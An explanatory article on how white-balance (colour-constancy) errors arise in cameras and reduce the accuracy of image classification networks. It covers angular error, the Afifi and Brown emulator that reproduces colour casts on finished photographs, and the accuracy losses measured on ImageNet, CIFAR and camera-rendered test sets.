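# How colour-constancy errors mislead image classification and segmentation networks

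## What is colour constancy, and how do cameras get it wrong?

Colour constancy is the ability to see or record an object's colour as the same under different lights. People have it to a large degree. Digital cameras imitate it with white balance, a processing step that estimates the colour of the light falling on the scene (the illuminant) and removes it from the picture. If the estimate is wrong, a tint called a colour cast stays over the whole photograph.

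A colour cast can change the label a recognition network gives an image. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) rendered one photograph with two white-balance settings. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that names the main object in an image, labelled one version "bee" and the other "rapeseed". In *Supplementary Materials for What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, they report that the older network AlexNet classified a photograph as "corn" at a setting of 7500 kelvin and as "packet" at 2850 kelvin. These figures are colour temperatures, which describe the colour of a light on a scale from orange at the low end to blue at the high end. Only the colours differed within each pair, and nobody had designed them to cause a mistake.

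### Light, surface and sensor

Each pixel of a camera sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter. Its reading mixes three things that the camera cannot observe separately: the spectrum of the illuminant, the share of each wavelength that the surface reflects, and the sensor's own sensitivity. Rota, Cogo and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction*, write the reading in channel k (red, green or blue) as

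ρ_k = ∫ E(λ) R(λ) S_k(λ) dλ

Here λ is the wavelength, E the illuminant, R the reflectance of the surface and S_k the sensitivity of the channel. The integral adds up the product of E, R and S_k over all wavelengths. Because the illuminant and reflectance enter only as a product, a reading alone can't determine either of them. A white wall in orange light and an orange wall in white light can produce the same three channel values.

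The human eye faces the same ambiguity, and the visual system uses context in the scene to keep colours fairly stable. It does not discount the illuminant completely, so a room at sunset still looks warm. This complicates the idea of a "correct" photograph. Afifi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography*, asked each picture's photographer to choose the white balance that looked most natural. Twenty viewers compared this version with a strictly neutral one and preferred the photographer's choice in about 72% of trials. Most error figures in the field, including those below, nevertheless treat the neutral version as correct, because a grey patch on a test chart defines it without relying on anyone's taste.

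A camera imitates colour constancy much more crudely. It multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by its own number, called a gain, and uses the same three gains for every pixel. This is the von Kries diagonal model (the gains fill the diagonal of a 3 × 3 matrix and the other entries are zero). Each gain is 1 divided by the reading that a white surface would give in that channel under the estimated illuminant.

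Suppose a camera's sensor records a white card under a household lamp as (0.8, 1.0, 0.5) in red, green and blue. Multiplying these values by the correct gains, (1.25, 1, 2), gives (1, 1, 1), a neutral white. In daylight, the same sensor records a white card as (0.5, 1.0, 0.67), so the correct gains are (2, 1, 1.5). If the camera mistakes the lamp for daylight and applies the daylight gains, the lamplit card becomes (1.6, 1.0, 0.75), which has an orange cast because it has too much red and too little blue. The same error affects every pixel in the frame, making its red value 1.6 times what it should be and its blue value a quarter too low.

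Even with the right gains, the model is exact only for greys. A grey surface reflects the same share r of every wavelength, so r moves outside the integral. Each channel's reading is then r times its reading for the white card, and the gains turn the three readings into (r, r, r). For a coloured surface, this would work only if each channel responded to a single wavelength. Real channels respond to broad bands, so the three gains guarantee correct values only for neutral colours, as Rota and colleagues note.

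### Angular error

Researchers score an illuminant estimate by its angular error. They treat the estimated and the true illuminant as arrows in a space whose axes are red, green and blue, and take the angle between the arrows:

angle = arccos( (a · b) / (|a| |b|) )

For the lamp and the daylight above, the dot product a · b is 0.8 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.735. The arrows have lengths of 1.375 and 1.303. The cosine is therefore 0.968 and the angle about 14.5 degrees.

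Angular error does not depend on brightness. As *Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images* (2025) illustrates, two colours that are scaled copies of each other have an angular error of zero. This suits white balance, which has to get the colour of the light right but not its strength. It is less convenient that angular error also leaves out the direction of the mistake, because five degrees towards green and five degrees towards orange get the same score but produce quite different pictures.

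Some papers use a variant, the reproduction angular error, which measures the error in the corrected white instead of in the estimate. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RL-AWB*, compute it by dividing the true illuminant by the estimated one, channel by channel, and measuring the angle between the quotient and pure white, (1, 1, 1). In the example, the quotient is the colour of the orange card, (1.6, 1.0, 0.75), and the angle is nearly 18 degrees. The same mistake can therefore have two different error values, so figures from different papers are comparable only if both use the same variant.

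### Inside the camera

Cameras apply white balance early in their processing, and later steps make a mistake in it hard to repair. Manufacturers differ in the details, but Afifi and Brown give a representative order of steps.

The processor starts from the raw image, the sensor's readings before any colour processing. Each pixel has recorded only one of the three colours, so the processor fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), and many cameras then reduce noise. For white balance, the camera next estimates the illuminant from the image or takes it from a preset chosen by the user, such as Daylight or Incandescent. After applying the gains, it multiplies each pixel by a full 3 × 3 matrix, which converts the sensor-specific colours into a device-independent colour space and corrects much of the error that the gains leave in coloured surfaces.

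The camera's processor then applies photo-finishing, a set of mostly nonlinear colour and tone changes that give a brand of camera its look. It adjusts hue and saturation through a lookup table, applies an exposure gain, and then applies a second lookup table that holds the manufacturer's colour preferences. It converts the result to sRGB, the standard colour format that most networks receive, and clips or compresses any colour that sRGB cannot represent. Finally, it applies a tone curve, which sets the contrast.

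A wrong estimate affects the colours twice in this process, because the camera also chooses its 3 × 3 matrix according to the illuminant. *Off the Planckian Locus* (Tedla, Little and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The camera reduces the illuminant to a single colour temperature and uses it to blend two stored matrices, one for incandescent light and one for daylight. This works for lights that resemble a glowing hot body, such as the sun and filament bulbs, but a single temperature describes many LEDs badly. When Tedla and colleagues gave the standard method the true illuminant for 237 test lights, the colours of a test chart were still off by 3.3 to 4.6 degrees on average, depending on the camera. Letting the matrix depend on two colour coordinates instead of one temperature reduced the error to between 2.7 and 3.6 degrees. So some colour error would remain in modern indoor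 photographs even if cameras always estimated the illuminant correctly.

A white-balance mistake is easy to undo in the raw image by dividing by the wrong gains and multiplying by the right ones. In the example, this means scaling red by 0.625 and blue by 1.33 at every pixel. After photo-finishing, no single set of three gains corrects every pixel. With the wrong gains, two grey cards under the lamp, one half as bright as the white card and the other a quarter as bright, read (0.8, 0.5, 0.375) and (0.4, 0.25, 0.19). An S-shaped tone curve such as 3x² − 2x³, which darkens shadows and lifts highlights, changes these values to (0.90, 0.50, 0.32) and (0.35, 0.16, 0.09). To bring red level with green, the brighter card now needs a red gain of 0.56 and the darker card one of 0.44, so any single gain leaves at least one card tinted. The white card also loses information, because its red value of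 1.6 exceeds the maximum of 1 and the excess is clipped.

A pure power-law curve does not have this effect, because it turns one fixed gain into another fixed gain, (gx)^p = g^p x^p. Many methods for undoing photo-finishing assume that it amounts to little more than such a curve. Afifi and Brown argue that this assumption fails for images from arbitrary cameras. In a later test that supports their argument, Afifi and Brown (2020), in *Deep White-Balance Editing*, found that three-gain methods left mean errors of 6.0 to 10.5 degrees on finished images even after undoing a power-law curve, compared with 3.1 to 4.5 degrees for nonlinear colour mappings. For the same reason, imitating a white-balance mistake on an ordinary sRGB photograph requires more than three gains.

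### When automatic white balance fails

Automatic white balance has to estimate the illuminant from the image, and every method relies on some regularity of ordinary scenes. The classic grey-world method assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey, so any tint in the average must come from the light. If yellow rapeseed fills the frame, the average is yellow because of the flowers, but the method attributes the yellow to the light. Its correction then pushes the flowers towards grey and anything white towards blue. Learned estimators replace the fixed rule with a network trained on photographs with known illuminants. They are more accurate on average, but different combinations of surface and light can still produce the same colours in an image.

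In mixed light, one set of three gains can't correct the whole image, even when the estimate is good. In a room with a lamp on one side and a window on the other, gains that suit the lamp give a white card near the window a blue cast (0.63, 1.0, 1.34), while gains that suit the window leave the lamp side orange. Some failures involve no estimation at all. A photographer who sets the camera to Daylight outdoors and forgets to change it indoors will repeat the example's 14.5-degree error in every shot.

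Afifi and colleagues tested a wide range of methods on 400 photographs from a Samsung S24 Ultra, taken indoors and outdoors at different times of day and night. Their own network, which uses the image's colours and the time and place of the shot, had the lowest mean error, at 1.84 degrees. Its median was 1.24 degrees, and both figures are a small fraction of the lamp-and-daylight mistake. However, its worst 5% of photographs averaged 9.17 degrees, and one was off by 35.42, while four methods with higher means stayed below 17 degrees on every image. The largest errors matter most for recognition because they produce the strong colour casts.

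Night scenes are harder because estimators depend on bright or nearly grey surfaces, which sensor noise obscures in the dark, and because the light tends to come from several artificial sources of different colours. Changing cameras adds to the difficulty. Sensors differ in sensitivity, so the same object under the same light gives different raw values. *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* (2025) shows this even for the cameras on the back of a single phone. To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues tested C5, a 2021 estimation network, on 700 night photographs from an iPhone 16 Pro and a Sony camera. They tested it once after training on photographs from the same collection and once after training on night photographs from a different camera. Their own method, RL-AWB, uses a network only to tune two settings of a statistical rule.

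| Test photographs | Method | Median error | Worst-quarter mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, day and night | Network with time and place | 1.24° | 4.41° | Afifi and colleagues |
| Phone, day and night | Grey-world | 6.01° | 12.43° | Afifi and colleagues |
| Night, familiar cameras | C5 | 1.71° | 6.05° | Lee and colleagues |
| Night, unfamiliar cameras | C5 | 9.12° | 23.4° | Lee and colleagues |
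| Night, unfamiliar cameras | RL-AWB | 3.03° | 5.36° | Lee and colleagues |

C5's median error grew more than fivefold on unfamiliar cameras, while RL-AWB's stayed close to the 3.01 degrees it had on familiar ones. A diffusion-based estimator in the same test failed on its worst quarter of images, with an average error of 90 degrees. Manufacturers can train or calibrate for each sensor they ship, so the unfamiliar-camera figures probably overstate the errors of a well-tuned phone. They are more relevant to a system that combines a new camera with an existing estimator.

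Strongly coloured LEDs in the dark are an extreme case. For *CHROMA-MILL*, Riubrogent-Comas, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026) photographed 50 indoor scenes under red, green, blue and white LEDs at eleven levels of brightness, and blended those captures to simulate intermediate colours of light. They compared each processed image with a bright capture of the same scene under white light, so their angles measure error in the image's colours, not in an estimate of the illuminant. Unprocessed images from their DSLR were off by 23 degrees on average. Combining a brightening method with a white-balance method left errors of 12 to 28 degrees, and several combinations made the colours worse than no processing at all. The group's own network, which does both jobs together, had an error of 11.5 degrees on the DSLR and 10.5 on a phone. These lights are far more saturated than ordinary street or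 room lighting and the test set had only eight scenes, so the figures are a poor guide to a typical evening photograph. They are relevant to stages, clubs, shop displays and homes with coloured bulbs.

Learned estimators can also make larger errors when brightness changes. A lamp's colour does not depend on its brightness, so an estimator should give the same answer when the lamp moves closer. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness*, tested this on 800 computer-rendered images, which combined 20 scenes, five illuminant colours and eight lamp positions. They trained six estimation networks on half of the lamp positions and tested them on the other half. Errors rose by 275 to 725 per cent, even though the scenes, viewpoints and illuminant colours stayed the same.

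The errors stayed small in degrees, even where they rose by a large percentage. FC4's error, for example, rose from 0.13 to 0.81 degrees, and no network exceeded 3 degrees on the test images. Part of the rise is probably ordinary overfitting, since thousands of training passes over 400 pictures push the training error close to zero, and part may come from shadows, which shift when the lamp moves. When Xie and colleagues trained the same six networks to tolerate changes in brightness, errors on two standard photographic datasets fell by about 5% on average, which suggests that brightness is a real but modest source of white-balance error in ordinary photographs.

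### The two recognition tasks

Classification means giving a whole image one label from a fixed list. The network computes a score for every class on the list, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct. Semantic segmentation means giving every pixel a label, such as road, sky or person, to produce a map of the scene. Its simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label. Intersection over union (IoU) is a stricter score, calculated for each class by dividing the overlap of the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. The mean over all classes is the mIoU. Pixel accuracy and mIoU can differ widely. For example, if a street scene has 950 pixels of road and 50 of a pedestrian, a network that labels everything as road has a pixel accuracy of 95%. Its IoU is 0.95 for road and 0 for the pedestrian, so its mIoU is only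 0.475.

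## How can a white-balance error be reproduced on an ordinary photograph?

Testing a network on white-balance errors requires labelled photographs that contain them, but the standard datasets have few. Most of their images come from the web, where people rarely upload pictures with strong colour casts. Afifi, Price and colleagues (2019) point out in *When Color Constancy Goes Wrong* that this biases such datasets towards correctly balanced images. Researchers could create the errors by reprocessing raw files with the wrong white-balance setting, but the datasets contain only finished sRGB images.

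Using new photographs takes a lot of work because someone has to label them. ImageNet, a standard benchmark for classifiers, has 1,000 classes, and labelling every pixel of one image for segmentation takes about an hour. Afifi and Brown built their camera-rendered test set from 518 suitable raw images they found in three public collections. They cropped the objects from these images and rendered them with different settings, which produced 15,098 test images but covered only ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks.

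The alternative is to alter the finished images. Three gains, one for each colour channel, are not enough for this, as the grey-card example showed. *Supplemental Material for When Color Constancy Goes Wrong* (Afifi, Price and colleagues, 2019) gives measurements from a photograph with a blue cast. On a scale from 0 to 255, a grey patch is (76, 115, 185) and a white part of a bridge is (170, 201, 254). Gains of 1.51 for red and 0.62 for blue make the patch neutral but turn the bridge orange, at (255, 201, 158).

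Researchers could also reconstruct the raw image by reversing the camera's processing. This requires careful calibration of the particular camera or special data stored with the image, and web photographs rarely come with either. A third option is to simulate the camera. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) describes a simulated camera pipeline that varies the white-balance gains, so the later steps act on wrong colours as they would in a real camera. How realistic the result is depends on how well the simulated steps match real ones.

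Afifi and Brown's white-balance emulator uses pairs of finished images to learn how colours change when the white-balance setting is wrong, then applies a similar change to a new photograph. It does not reconstruct or simulate anything inside the camera.

### Learning from pairs of images

The data and most of the procedure come from a method that Afifi, Price and colleagues developed for the opposite task, removing colour casts from finished photographs. They started from two public collections of raw images in which every scene contains a colour chart. They rendered each scene in Adobe Camera Raw with several white-balance settings and picture styles, and made a correct version by setting the white balance from the chart's middle grey patches.

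For the emulator, Afifi and Brown used 1,797 of the correct images and ten renderings of each, 17,970 renderings in all. The ten renderings combine five colour temperatures (2850, 3800, 5500, 6500 and 7500 kelvin) with two photo-finishing styles, Adobe Standard and Camera Standard. Each temperature is that of the light the camera corrects for, so the colour cast is opposite to that light's colour. The 2850 K setting adds blue to offset orange lamplight, which turns a daylight scene blue. The 7500 K setting corrects for bluish shade and makes the same scene too orange.

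The next step is to find a formula for each pair that turns the correct colours into the wrong ones. The emulator first expands the red, green and blue values of a pixel into nine numbers:

φ(R, G, B) = (R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B²)

A 3 × 9 matrix M then turns these nine terms into the new red, green and blue values, with one row of weights for each output channel. The squares and products let the size of the change depend on a pixel's brightness and saturation, which is impossible with three fixed gains. There is no constant term, so pure black stays black.

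The weights come from a least-squares fit:

M = arg min ‖ M φ(I_corr) − I_t ‖_F

Here I_corr contains the pixel colours of the correct image, and I_t contains those of the same image rendered at temperature t. The Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Fitting gives the 27 weights that bring the predicted colours as close as possible to the camera's over all pixels, regardless of where each pixel lies in the image.

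### Finding and blending the matrices

A new photograph has no version with the wrong white balance, so the emulator uses matrices from example images with similar colours. The images don't need to show the same subject, so a photograph of a brown dog may match one of a wooden table.

To compare colours, the emulator describes each image by a histogram of the ratios between its channels. For each pixel it computes

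u = log R − log G and v = log R − log B

The values u and v do not depend on brightness. For example, (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) both give u = 0.69 and v = 1.39. The pixel goes into the matching cell of a grid with a weight of √(R² + G² + B²), so bright pixels count for more. Two more grids use green and blue as the reference channel. In the parent method, each grid has 60 × 60 cells, for a total of 10,800 numbers per image. The method normalises the grids, takes square roots, and reduces the result to 55 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images differ most.

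The emulator retrieves the 25 example images whose 55 numbers are closest to those of the new photograph. For each of the ten renderings, it then blends the 25 corresponding matrices. The weight of neighbour j depends on its distance d_j:

α_j = exp(−d_j² / 2σ²) / Σ_k exp(−d_k² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.25

With only three neighbours, at distances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the exponentials are 0.92, 0.73 and 0.49. Dividing each by their sum, 2.14, gives weights of about 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. If the first entries of the three matrices were 1.40, 1.30 and 1.10, the blend's first entry would be 1.30.

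Each pixel of the output image is the blended matrix multiplied by φ of the corresponding input pixel. The following matrix is invented to illustrate this step.

| Output | R | G | B | RG | RB | GB | R² | G² | B² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

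For a mid-grey pixel, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the three linear terms are each 0.5 and the six squares and products are each 0.25. The new red value is 1.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.61. Green stays at 0.50, and blue becomes 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.35, so the grey turns orange. A lighter grey, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), becomes (0.92, 0.80, 0.61). Its tint is weaker, with red exceeding green by 15%, compared with more than 20% for the mid-grey.

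On 2019 hardware, the emulator took 7.3 seconds on a processor, or one second on a graphics card, to make all ten versions of a 12-megapixel photograph. Afifi and Brown published the code with a demonstration that runs the 19-layer classifier VGG-19 on randomly chosen versions of one hamster photograph. In ten draws, VGG-19 classified the photograph as "hen" five times, "toy poodle" three times and "hamster" twice.

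### How close is the output to a real camera's?

Afifi and Brown measure the emulator's accuracy with Delta E 2000, a standard formula for the difference between two colours. It compares their lightness, hue and chroma (strength of colour), and weights these differences because the eye is more sensitive to some than to others. The International Commission on Illumination, which defined the formula, intended a difference of 1 to be just noticeable.

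In practice the threshold varies with viewing conditions, as dental studies illustrate. *Assessment of toothbrushing, bleaching pen and bleaching mouthwash in removing stains* uses 0.8 as the smallest visible difference and 1.8 as the largest acceptable one. *Perceptibility and Acceptability Thresholds for Color Differences in Ceramic Shade Tabs* reports a visibility threshold of about 2.3, from a test in which 20 dentists and 20 patients compared pairs of ceramic samples. The invented matrix above shifts its mid-grey pixel by about 17, well above all three values.

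The supplement to the 2019 paper compares emulated and camera-rendered versions of one photograph at 2850 K and 7500 K, in both photo-finishing styles. Afifi and Brown found differences of 3.2, 3.8, 4.1 and 4.7 between the versions. Viewers could probably see differences of this size with the images side by side, but they are small compared with a strong colour cast.

That photograph seems to have been an easy one. In *Deep White-Balance Editing*, Afifi and Brown tested the emulator on two large collections. The mean difference was 7.9 on 10,242 images and 6.8 on another 29,980, with medians of 6.6 and 5.8. In the first collection, a quarter of the images were off by more than 10. Both collections mix renderings with different white-balance settings. The emulator is not designed for inputs that already have a cast, so if some of these did, the figures overstate its error on well-balanced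 photographs. Still, they suggest that a typical emulated image has a plausible cast but not exactly the colours the camera would have produced.

For recognition, it matters more whether a network gives the emulated image the same label as the real one. In one example from the supplement, AlexNet labelled a correctly balanced photograph "fox squirrel", the camera's renderings at 2850 K and 3800 K "lynx", and the one at 7500 K "Egyptian cat". It gave each of the three emulated versions the same label as the matching camera rendering. One photograph can't establish how often the labels agree, so the camera-rendered test set is a useful check on results from the emulated one.

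### Why not use random colour changes?

Programmers can already vary the colours of training images with a simple method called colour jitter. Afifi and Brown compared the emulator with two common forms of it. RGB jitter adds a random number to each channel. HSV jitter shifts every pixel's hue by a random amount and multiplies its saturation and brightness by random factors. Both can produce colours that cameras almost never produce, such as green skin or purple grass.

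A white-balance error multiplies the colour channels, so black stays black and bright greys change a great deal. RGB jitter adds to the channels instead. If it adds 0.2 to red, black becomes a dark red, (0.2, 0, 0), while white stays white because its red value is already at the maximum. The jitter therefore tints the shadows but not the highlights, which is roughly the reverse of a white-balance error.

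A hue shift doesn't reproduce a white-balance error because it leaves greys unchanged. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and greys have no hue, so rotating the wheel by a third turns green grass blue but leaves a grey road as it was. A wrong white balance tints both. Shifting the three colour channels independently and at random can push an image towards green or magenta as easily as towards orange or blue, whereas daylight and filament lamps vary mainly between orange and blue.

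The contrast is partly due to the strength of the jitter. Afifi and Brown tried several settings and kept those that worked best in their experiments. Their RGB jitter shifts had a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If the channels run from 0 to 1, nearly half of such shifts exceed 0.5 in magnitude. Milder jitter would look less strange, but a hue shift of any size leaves greys unchanged.

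*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, excludes hue shifts from its simulated lighting because they can alter an object's own colour. It varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness instead. These changes largely preserve the hues of objects, but they cannot tint a grey wall, so they do not imitate a colour cast. *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) colours its training images with random illuminants purely to add variety, and some are more extreme than a real camera's white balance may ever produce. Such unrealistic colours may be useful in training, but they are a problem in a test set because accuracy on images of purple grass is a poor guide to accuracy on badly balanced photographs.

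### Limits of the emulator

The emulator offers only five temperatures, and Afifi and Brown note that one of them usually looks similar to the correct white balance. An average over all ten versions therefore understates the effect of strong colour casts, because it includes images with almost no cast. Half of the versions also use a different photo-finishing style from the correct example images, so they differ in more than white balance.

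Afifi and Brown's later neural network is more flexible. It produces a 2850 K and a 7500 K version of a photograph and mixes them to imitate any temperature t in between. The share of the 2850 K version is

b = (1/t − 1/7500) / (1/2850 − 1/7500)

At 5500 K, the blending weight b is 0.22, so the result combines 22% of the 2850 K image with 78% of the 7500 K image. On the two large collections, this network reduced the mean colour difference to 6.0 and 5.2. The network still covers only the range between two settings, which excludes the green cast of a poor LED.

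A harder problem is that a correctly balanced photograph no longer shows directly what light it was taken in. At a setting of 2850 K, a scene lit by a filament lamp should hardly change, while a daylight scene should turn blue. But a white card looks the same in both after correct balancing, so the emulator can infer the light only from the overall mix of colours, such as blue sky or brown furniture. If the 25 neighbours come from both kinds of scene, their blend may suit neither. This probably explains some of the colour differences in the large test.

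The example images also limit what the emulator can imitate. They come from seven Canon, Nikon and Fujifilm cameras and no phones, which may process colours differently. *Perception-Inspired Color Space Design for Photo White Balance Editing* (2025) still uses 12,000 images from this collection to train a correction method. The blending formula cannot detect when a photograph is unlike all the examples, because its weights always add up to 1 even if the nearest neighbour is far away. The emulator may also handle strong colours poorly, since its parent method fails on some images that combine a heavy cast with many saturated colours. In the published failure example, the remaining difference exceeds 14 on the Delta E 2000 scale.

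The emulator applies one matrix to every pixel, so it cannot reproduce the local tone adjustments that some cameras make or the uneven casts of mixed lighting. Work on correcting mixed lighting suggests that joining two emulated versions with a mask would not be an easy way to reproduce uneven casts. Some correction methods blend several preset renderings of a photograph, and *sRGB-LSMI* (2025) reports that such linear blends are inherently limited.

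The emulator assumes that its input is correctly balanced. *Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing*, Afifi's doctoral thesis (2021), keeps this assumption, which is reasonable for most web photographs but not all. If a photograph is already too orange, the 2850 K version adds blue and may bring it closer to neutral, while the 7500 K version makes the cast stronger than intended. The dataset's labels do not show which photographs are affected.

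## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose?

The classifiers that Afifi and Brown tested lost between 6 and 24 percentage points of top-1 accuracy when the test images had the wrong white balance. The loss depended more on the photographs than on the network. These figures are all for classifiers from the 2010s.

### The ImageNet test

The largest test used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are not used for training. Afifi and Brown left out 899 greyscale pictures and used their emulator to make ten altered versions of each of the other 49,101, producing 491,010 test images. Six networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs then classified the originals and the altered versions.

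Afifi and Brown published only the change in accuracy. The original accuracies below come from PyTorch, a software library that distributes standard trained copies of all six networks. The copies Afifi and Brown tested may have differed slightly. Leaving out the greyscale pictures should matter little. De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, also kept 49,101 colour images from the validation set, and their accuracies for AlexNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet are within 0.2 points of PyTorch's.

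| Network | Original accuracy | Loss in points | Accuracy left | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 11.2 | 45.3% | 20% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 10.4 | 61.2% | 15% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 10.2 | 62.2% | 14% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 10.7 | 59.1% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 11.1 | 65.0% | 15% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 10.9 | 66.5% | 14% |

The relative loss is the share of its correct answers that a network loses. AlexNet's accuracy, for example, fell by 11.2 points from 56.5, or about a fifth. Between AlexNet in 2012 and the ResNets in 2015, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by about 20 points, but the loss from wrong white balance barely changed.

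Whether the newer networks were more robust depends on the measure. They kept a larger share of their correct answers than AlexNet did, but their error rates rose by a larger proportion because they started lower. ResNet-101's error rate rose from 22.6% to 33.5%, an increase of almost half, while AlexNet's rose by about a quarter.

A drop in top-1 accuracy is a net figure. A colour cast sometimes corrects a wrong prediction, which offsets part of the loss, or replaces one wrong label with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The share of images whose predicted label changed is therefore at least as large as the drop in accuracy, and probably larger.

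The score also doesn't reflect how bad a mistake is. In one set of examples, Afifi and Brown gave ResNet-50 three photographs of cats that a camera had rendered with the wrong setting. The network labelled them "lynx", "doormat" and "cup". Each label counts as one error, although "lynx" is a less serious mistake because a lynx is a kind of cat.

### Mild and strong casts in the same average

The ImageNet losses are averages that include versions with hardly any colour cast, so they could understate the loss under strong casts. The difference between two colour temperature settings is usually given in mireds, found by dividing one million by each temperature and taking the difference. This scale is used because equal steps in the reciprocal of colour temperature look roughly equal, unlike equal steps in colour temperature itself.

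Suppose the correct setting for a scene is 5000 K, or 200 mireds. The emulator's five temperatures then miss it by these amounts:

| Setting | Distance from 5000 K | Resulting cast |
|---|---|---|
| 2850 K | 151 mireds | Strong blue |
| 3800 K | 63 mireds | Moderate blue |
| 5500 K | 18 mireds | Almost none |
| 6500 K | 46 mireds | Mild orange |
| 7500 K | 67 mireds | Moderate orange |

Only one of the five settings gives a strong cast. If ResNet-50 lost no accuracy on the 5500 K versions, it would have to lose an average of 13.9 points on the other four to produce the published average loss of 11.1. If the loss grew in proportion to the distance, it would be about 3 points at 5500 K and 24 points at 2850 K. These figures are only illustrations, because Afifi and Brown do not break the ImageNet results down by temperature. But a strong cast very probably lowers accuracy by much more than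 11 points.

In everyday use the loss is much smaller, because most photographs have roughly the right white balance. If one photograph in twenty had errors like those in the test, ResNet-50's accuracy over all photographs would fall by about half a point. The larger loss would affect people whose photographs repeatedly have the same error, such as a photographer who leaves the camera on its Daylight setting indoors.

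### Smaller images, larger losses

Afifi and Brown used smaller datasets for experiments that required training, because adding ten versions of each of ImageNet's roughly one million training images was impractical. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 × 32 pixel photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each dataset has 10,000 test images, from which the emulator generated 100,000.

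They trained a small network, SmallNet, from scratch on CIFAR-10. They also adjusted AlexNet's weights to recognise the new classes, enlarging the images to the 227 × 227 pixels it requires. The table gives results for networks trained on unaltered images. Its last two rows are for the camera-rendered test set.

| Network | Test set | Original accuracy | With wrong white balance | Loss in points | Relative loss |
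|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNet | CIFAR-10, emulated | 79.9% | 65.5% | 14.4 | 18% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10, emulated | 93.3% | 79.7% | 13.6 | 15% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100, emulated | 76.8% | 52.6% | 24.2 | 32% |
| SmallNet | Camera-rendered | 46.7% | 40.4% | 6.3 | 13% |
| AlexNet | Camera-rendered | 79.2% | 73.4% | 5.8 | 7% |

AlexNet made three times as many mistakes on the emulated CIFAR-10 images as on the originals. It lost almost a third of its correct answers on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but only a fifth on ImageNet, which has a thousand. The number of classes therefore can't fully explain the losses, although having more classes means that more pairs look alike, so a smaller change can move an image from one class to another.

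Image size may also matter. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them adds no detail, so they contain much less shape and texture information than ImageNet images. The network may therefore rely more on colour to classify them.

### Photographs rendered from raw files

The camera-rendered test set was made without the emulator. Afifi and Brown took 518 raw files from the HDR+ Burst Photography, MIT-Adobe FiveK and RAISE collections and rendered them in Adobe Camera Raw, in two photo-finishing styles. The set has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

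For the baseline, they rendered the same files with automatic white balance and removed results with a noticeable colour cast. They tested the networks they had already trained on CIFAR-10.

Even with good white balance, SmallNet's accuracy was 33 points lower on these photographs than on CIFAR-10's own test images, and AlexNet's was 14 points lower. For both networks, this drop was more than twice as large as the drop caused by incorrect white balance.

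The 15,098 images also come from only 518 raw files, about 29 images per file, and a network that misclassifies one version of a scene tends to misclassify the others. If each raw file counts as one independent unit, an accuracy near 79% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with about 0.2 for the ImageNet test. The uncertainty in the loss should be smaller than 1.8 points, because the same scenes appear before and after the change. Still, the difference between SmallNet's loss of 6.3 points and AlexNet's of 5.8 is too small to be meaningful.

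### Why is the loss about half as large?

Both networks lost less than half as many points on the camera-rendered images as on the emulated CIFAR-10 images. This difference could have several causes, which the published results do not fully separate.

The camera-rendered and emulated tests use different photographs, and a network can lose accuracy only on images it had classified correctly. SmallNet was already wrong on more than half of the camera-rendered baseline. If it had lost the same share of its correct answers as on the emulated images, its accuracy would have fallen by 8.4 points, fairly close to the actual 6.3. The same calculation for AlexNet gives 11.5 points, about double the actual 5.8. Lower starting accuracy therefore explains much of the difference between the tests for SmallNet but little of it for AlexNet.

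Resolution could help explain AlexNet's result. Afifi and Brown distribute the camera-rendered images at 32, 224 and 227 pixels, so AlexNet could receive detail that the enlarged CIFAR images lacked. But SmallNet accepts only 32 × 32 pixels, and its accuracy loss also fell by more than half. Cropping may have made the objects larger and clearer for both networks, but its effect is hard to estimate without running them on uncropped images.

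The emulator may also have made the task harder than a real camera would. Its colours differ visibly from a camera's on average, as the large colour-difference tests showed. It may find poorly matched example images for CIFAR pictures, because a 32 × 32 picture has only 1,024 pixels from which to build the colour histogram, and a single object often fills the frame.

The emulated images also differ from the original CIFAR photographs in photo-finishing, because they imitate two Adobe styles while the originals came from many unknown cameras. Some of the accuracy loss on the emulated images could therefore come from changes in tone and contrast. In the camera-rendered set, by contrast, the same raw converter produced both the baseline and the altered images.

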